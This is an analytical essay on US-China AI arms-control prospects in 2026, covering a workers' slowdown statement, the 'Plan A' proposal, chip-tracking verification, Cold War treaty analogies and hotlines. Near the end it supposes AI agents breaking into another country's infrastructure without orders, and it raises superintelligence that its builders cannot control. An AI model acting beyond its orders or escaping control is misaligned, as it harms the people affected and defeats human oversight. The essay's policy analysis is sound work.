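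After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, according to the same report. The two governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Nothing they had announced by then limited how fast either country could develop AI.

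### The employees' statement

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They turned to the government because no single company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

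Willison (2026) reports that the statement soon had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries. Of those signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, and all but 18 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The list is good evidence that many people who build American AI want there to be a way to slow its development, but it provides almost no evidence about their Chinese counterparts, whose government would have to agree to the same mechanism.

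### MacAskill's convention

In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention on the intelligence explosion. Governments would decide in advance what counts as its start. When it started, the leading countries would pause briefly while delegates drafted treaties on how to govern what followed.

A brief pause requires less trust than a long one, because a country that cheats gains less. But negotiators would have to work fast. The 50 countries that wrote the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in 1945 took two months, although the great powers had already agreed on much of the draft. Governments might also argue about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. In 2026, evaluators disagreed even about whether AI progress was accelerating.

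### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

In the plan's timetable, summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI develops rapidly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers pause at models about as capable as human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. Companies then deploy millions of these models, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Life would still change very quickly. Only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

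The plan is also meant to stop a few executives or officials from monopolising superintelligence. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that it would let outsiders see AI research and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. The United States would therefore give up much of its lead, which matters most to people who want the country to win.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would have countries hold off on building superintelligence until they could do so safely, however long that took. The paper concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it argues that racing would be worse.

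### Counting chips

Chips are easier to control than software because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. A monitoring system could work like this:

1. The factory gives every chip an identity number and reports who bought it.
2. The buyer installs it in a registered data centre, where inspectors count the chips and compare the number with the electricity the site uses.
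3. The operator keeps records of what the chips compute. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers they trust and see whether the results match.
4. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity data and whistleblowers.

Rerunning a random sample of declared work is a good way to catch lies about it. If an operator divides its records into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50, inspectors who rerun 50 pieces chosen at random have a more than 90 percent chance of finding at least one false piece.

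Hidden chips are a harder problem. Plan A aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, using audited data centres called "whitesites". If the world had 20 million advanced chips, 300,000 would remain untracked. A treaty might ban training runs of more than 10^25 operations, the level above which European Union law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that limit in about a month, and all 300,000 would reach it in about a day.

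Tracking 98.5 percent of chips might therefore prevent a cheat from winning, even though it would not prevent a forbidden training run. The tracked chips would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, a secret project that had every hidden chip would be about 20 months behind a project that used all the tracked ones. The secret project would also need several hundred megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide in one place. But the legal projects' lead would shrink during a pause, because they would stand still while the secret one caught up. Plan A therefore needs its best monitoring in the mid-2030s.

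Better methods also weaken any limit on chips. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, roughly the past rate for language models, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 40 in five years. No inspector could find every group of 40 chips. Plan A allows one to two years to develop the monitoring technology and assumes that governments have about ten years before untracked chips become too dangerous. A forum response titled *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to slow the research that finds better methods. Restricting that research would address the objection, but governments would have to police what scientists write and discuss, which is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

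### The Baruch Plan and the missile treaties

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material. Inspection alone seemed too weak, because the same materials could be used in a power station or a weapon. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

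The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all atomic bombs banned and destroyed first and controls set up later. It also refused to give up its veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies in 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements that limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They later accepted much more intrusive checks. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 shorter- and medium-range missiles, and each stationed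 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

The biggest difference between the 1946 and 1972 negotiations was that the two countries had become roughly equal in nuclear strength. In 1946, Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project, while trusting the United States to give up its own bombs later. By 1972 either country could destroy the other, and a few hidden launchers would not have changed that. The 1972 limits were also modest, and neither country had to admit inspectors to verify them.

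AI in 2026 looks more like 1946. One country is ahead, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during negotiations, which also resembles the sequence Baruch proposed. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer to catch up before they sign anything. Plan A would address this by letting China catch up under the agreement, but that makes the plan harder to win support for in Washington.

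A country that builds superintelligence might not be able to control it, whereas a country that built an atomic bomb could expect to. This difference favours an agreement on AI because it gives each government a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. That reason applies only if they believe in the danger, which Trump has called a hoax.

The 1972 agreements also had a flaw that an AI treaty could repeat. They froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on chips would give companies a similar reason to work harder on better methods.

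### The sceptics' case

Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US and China are still fighting over the technology they would have to regulate together. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

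Plan A's supporters describe its verification as "trustless", meaning that neither side has to believe the other's promises. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* also argues that the plan's weakest point is how people behave, although it describes the plan as the best blueprint so far.

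Friedman is right that verification cannot give rivals a reason to agree, but the same was true of the missile treaties, some of which lasted for decades. I worry more about the first count of chips, because Chinese companies already have many smuggled chips, and a government that declared them would be admitting how it got around American law. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might help, though it would reward the smuggling.

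The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when countries sign a ban without inspections. People who want to win the AI race can fairly cite it against a treaty based on promises, but it is weaker evidence against one with inspectors at the data centres.

### Steps that need less trust

Some forms of cooperation are useful even if each government expects the other to cheat on larger promises. A hotline is the simplest. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, describes a similar problem with AI. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

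A hotline is useful only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The governments also need to agree on what to report. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. A company may not know for days whether its AI agents caused a problem, and a government may not want to admit it.

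Bessent has proposed sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could enforce these duties on its own companies, and neither would lose much if the other enforced them badly. Sharing safety research carries more risk, since some methods that make a model obey people also make it more useful to an army. Governments could start by sharing ways to detect deception or prevent theft, which help a rival less.

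These steps would not slow AI development by themselves, but they could give officials practice in working together and let engineers test monitoring equipment before anyone depends on it. Limits could take years to follow, as they did in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles nine years later.
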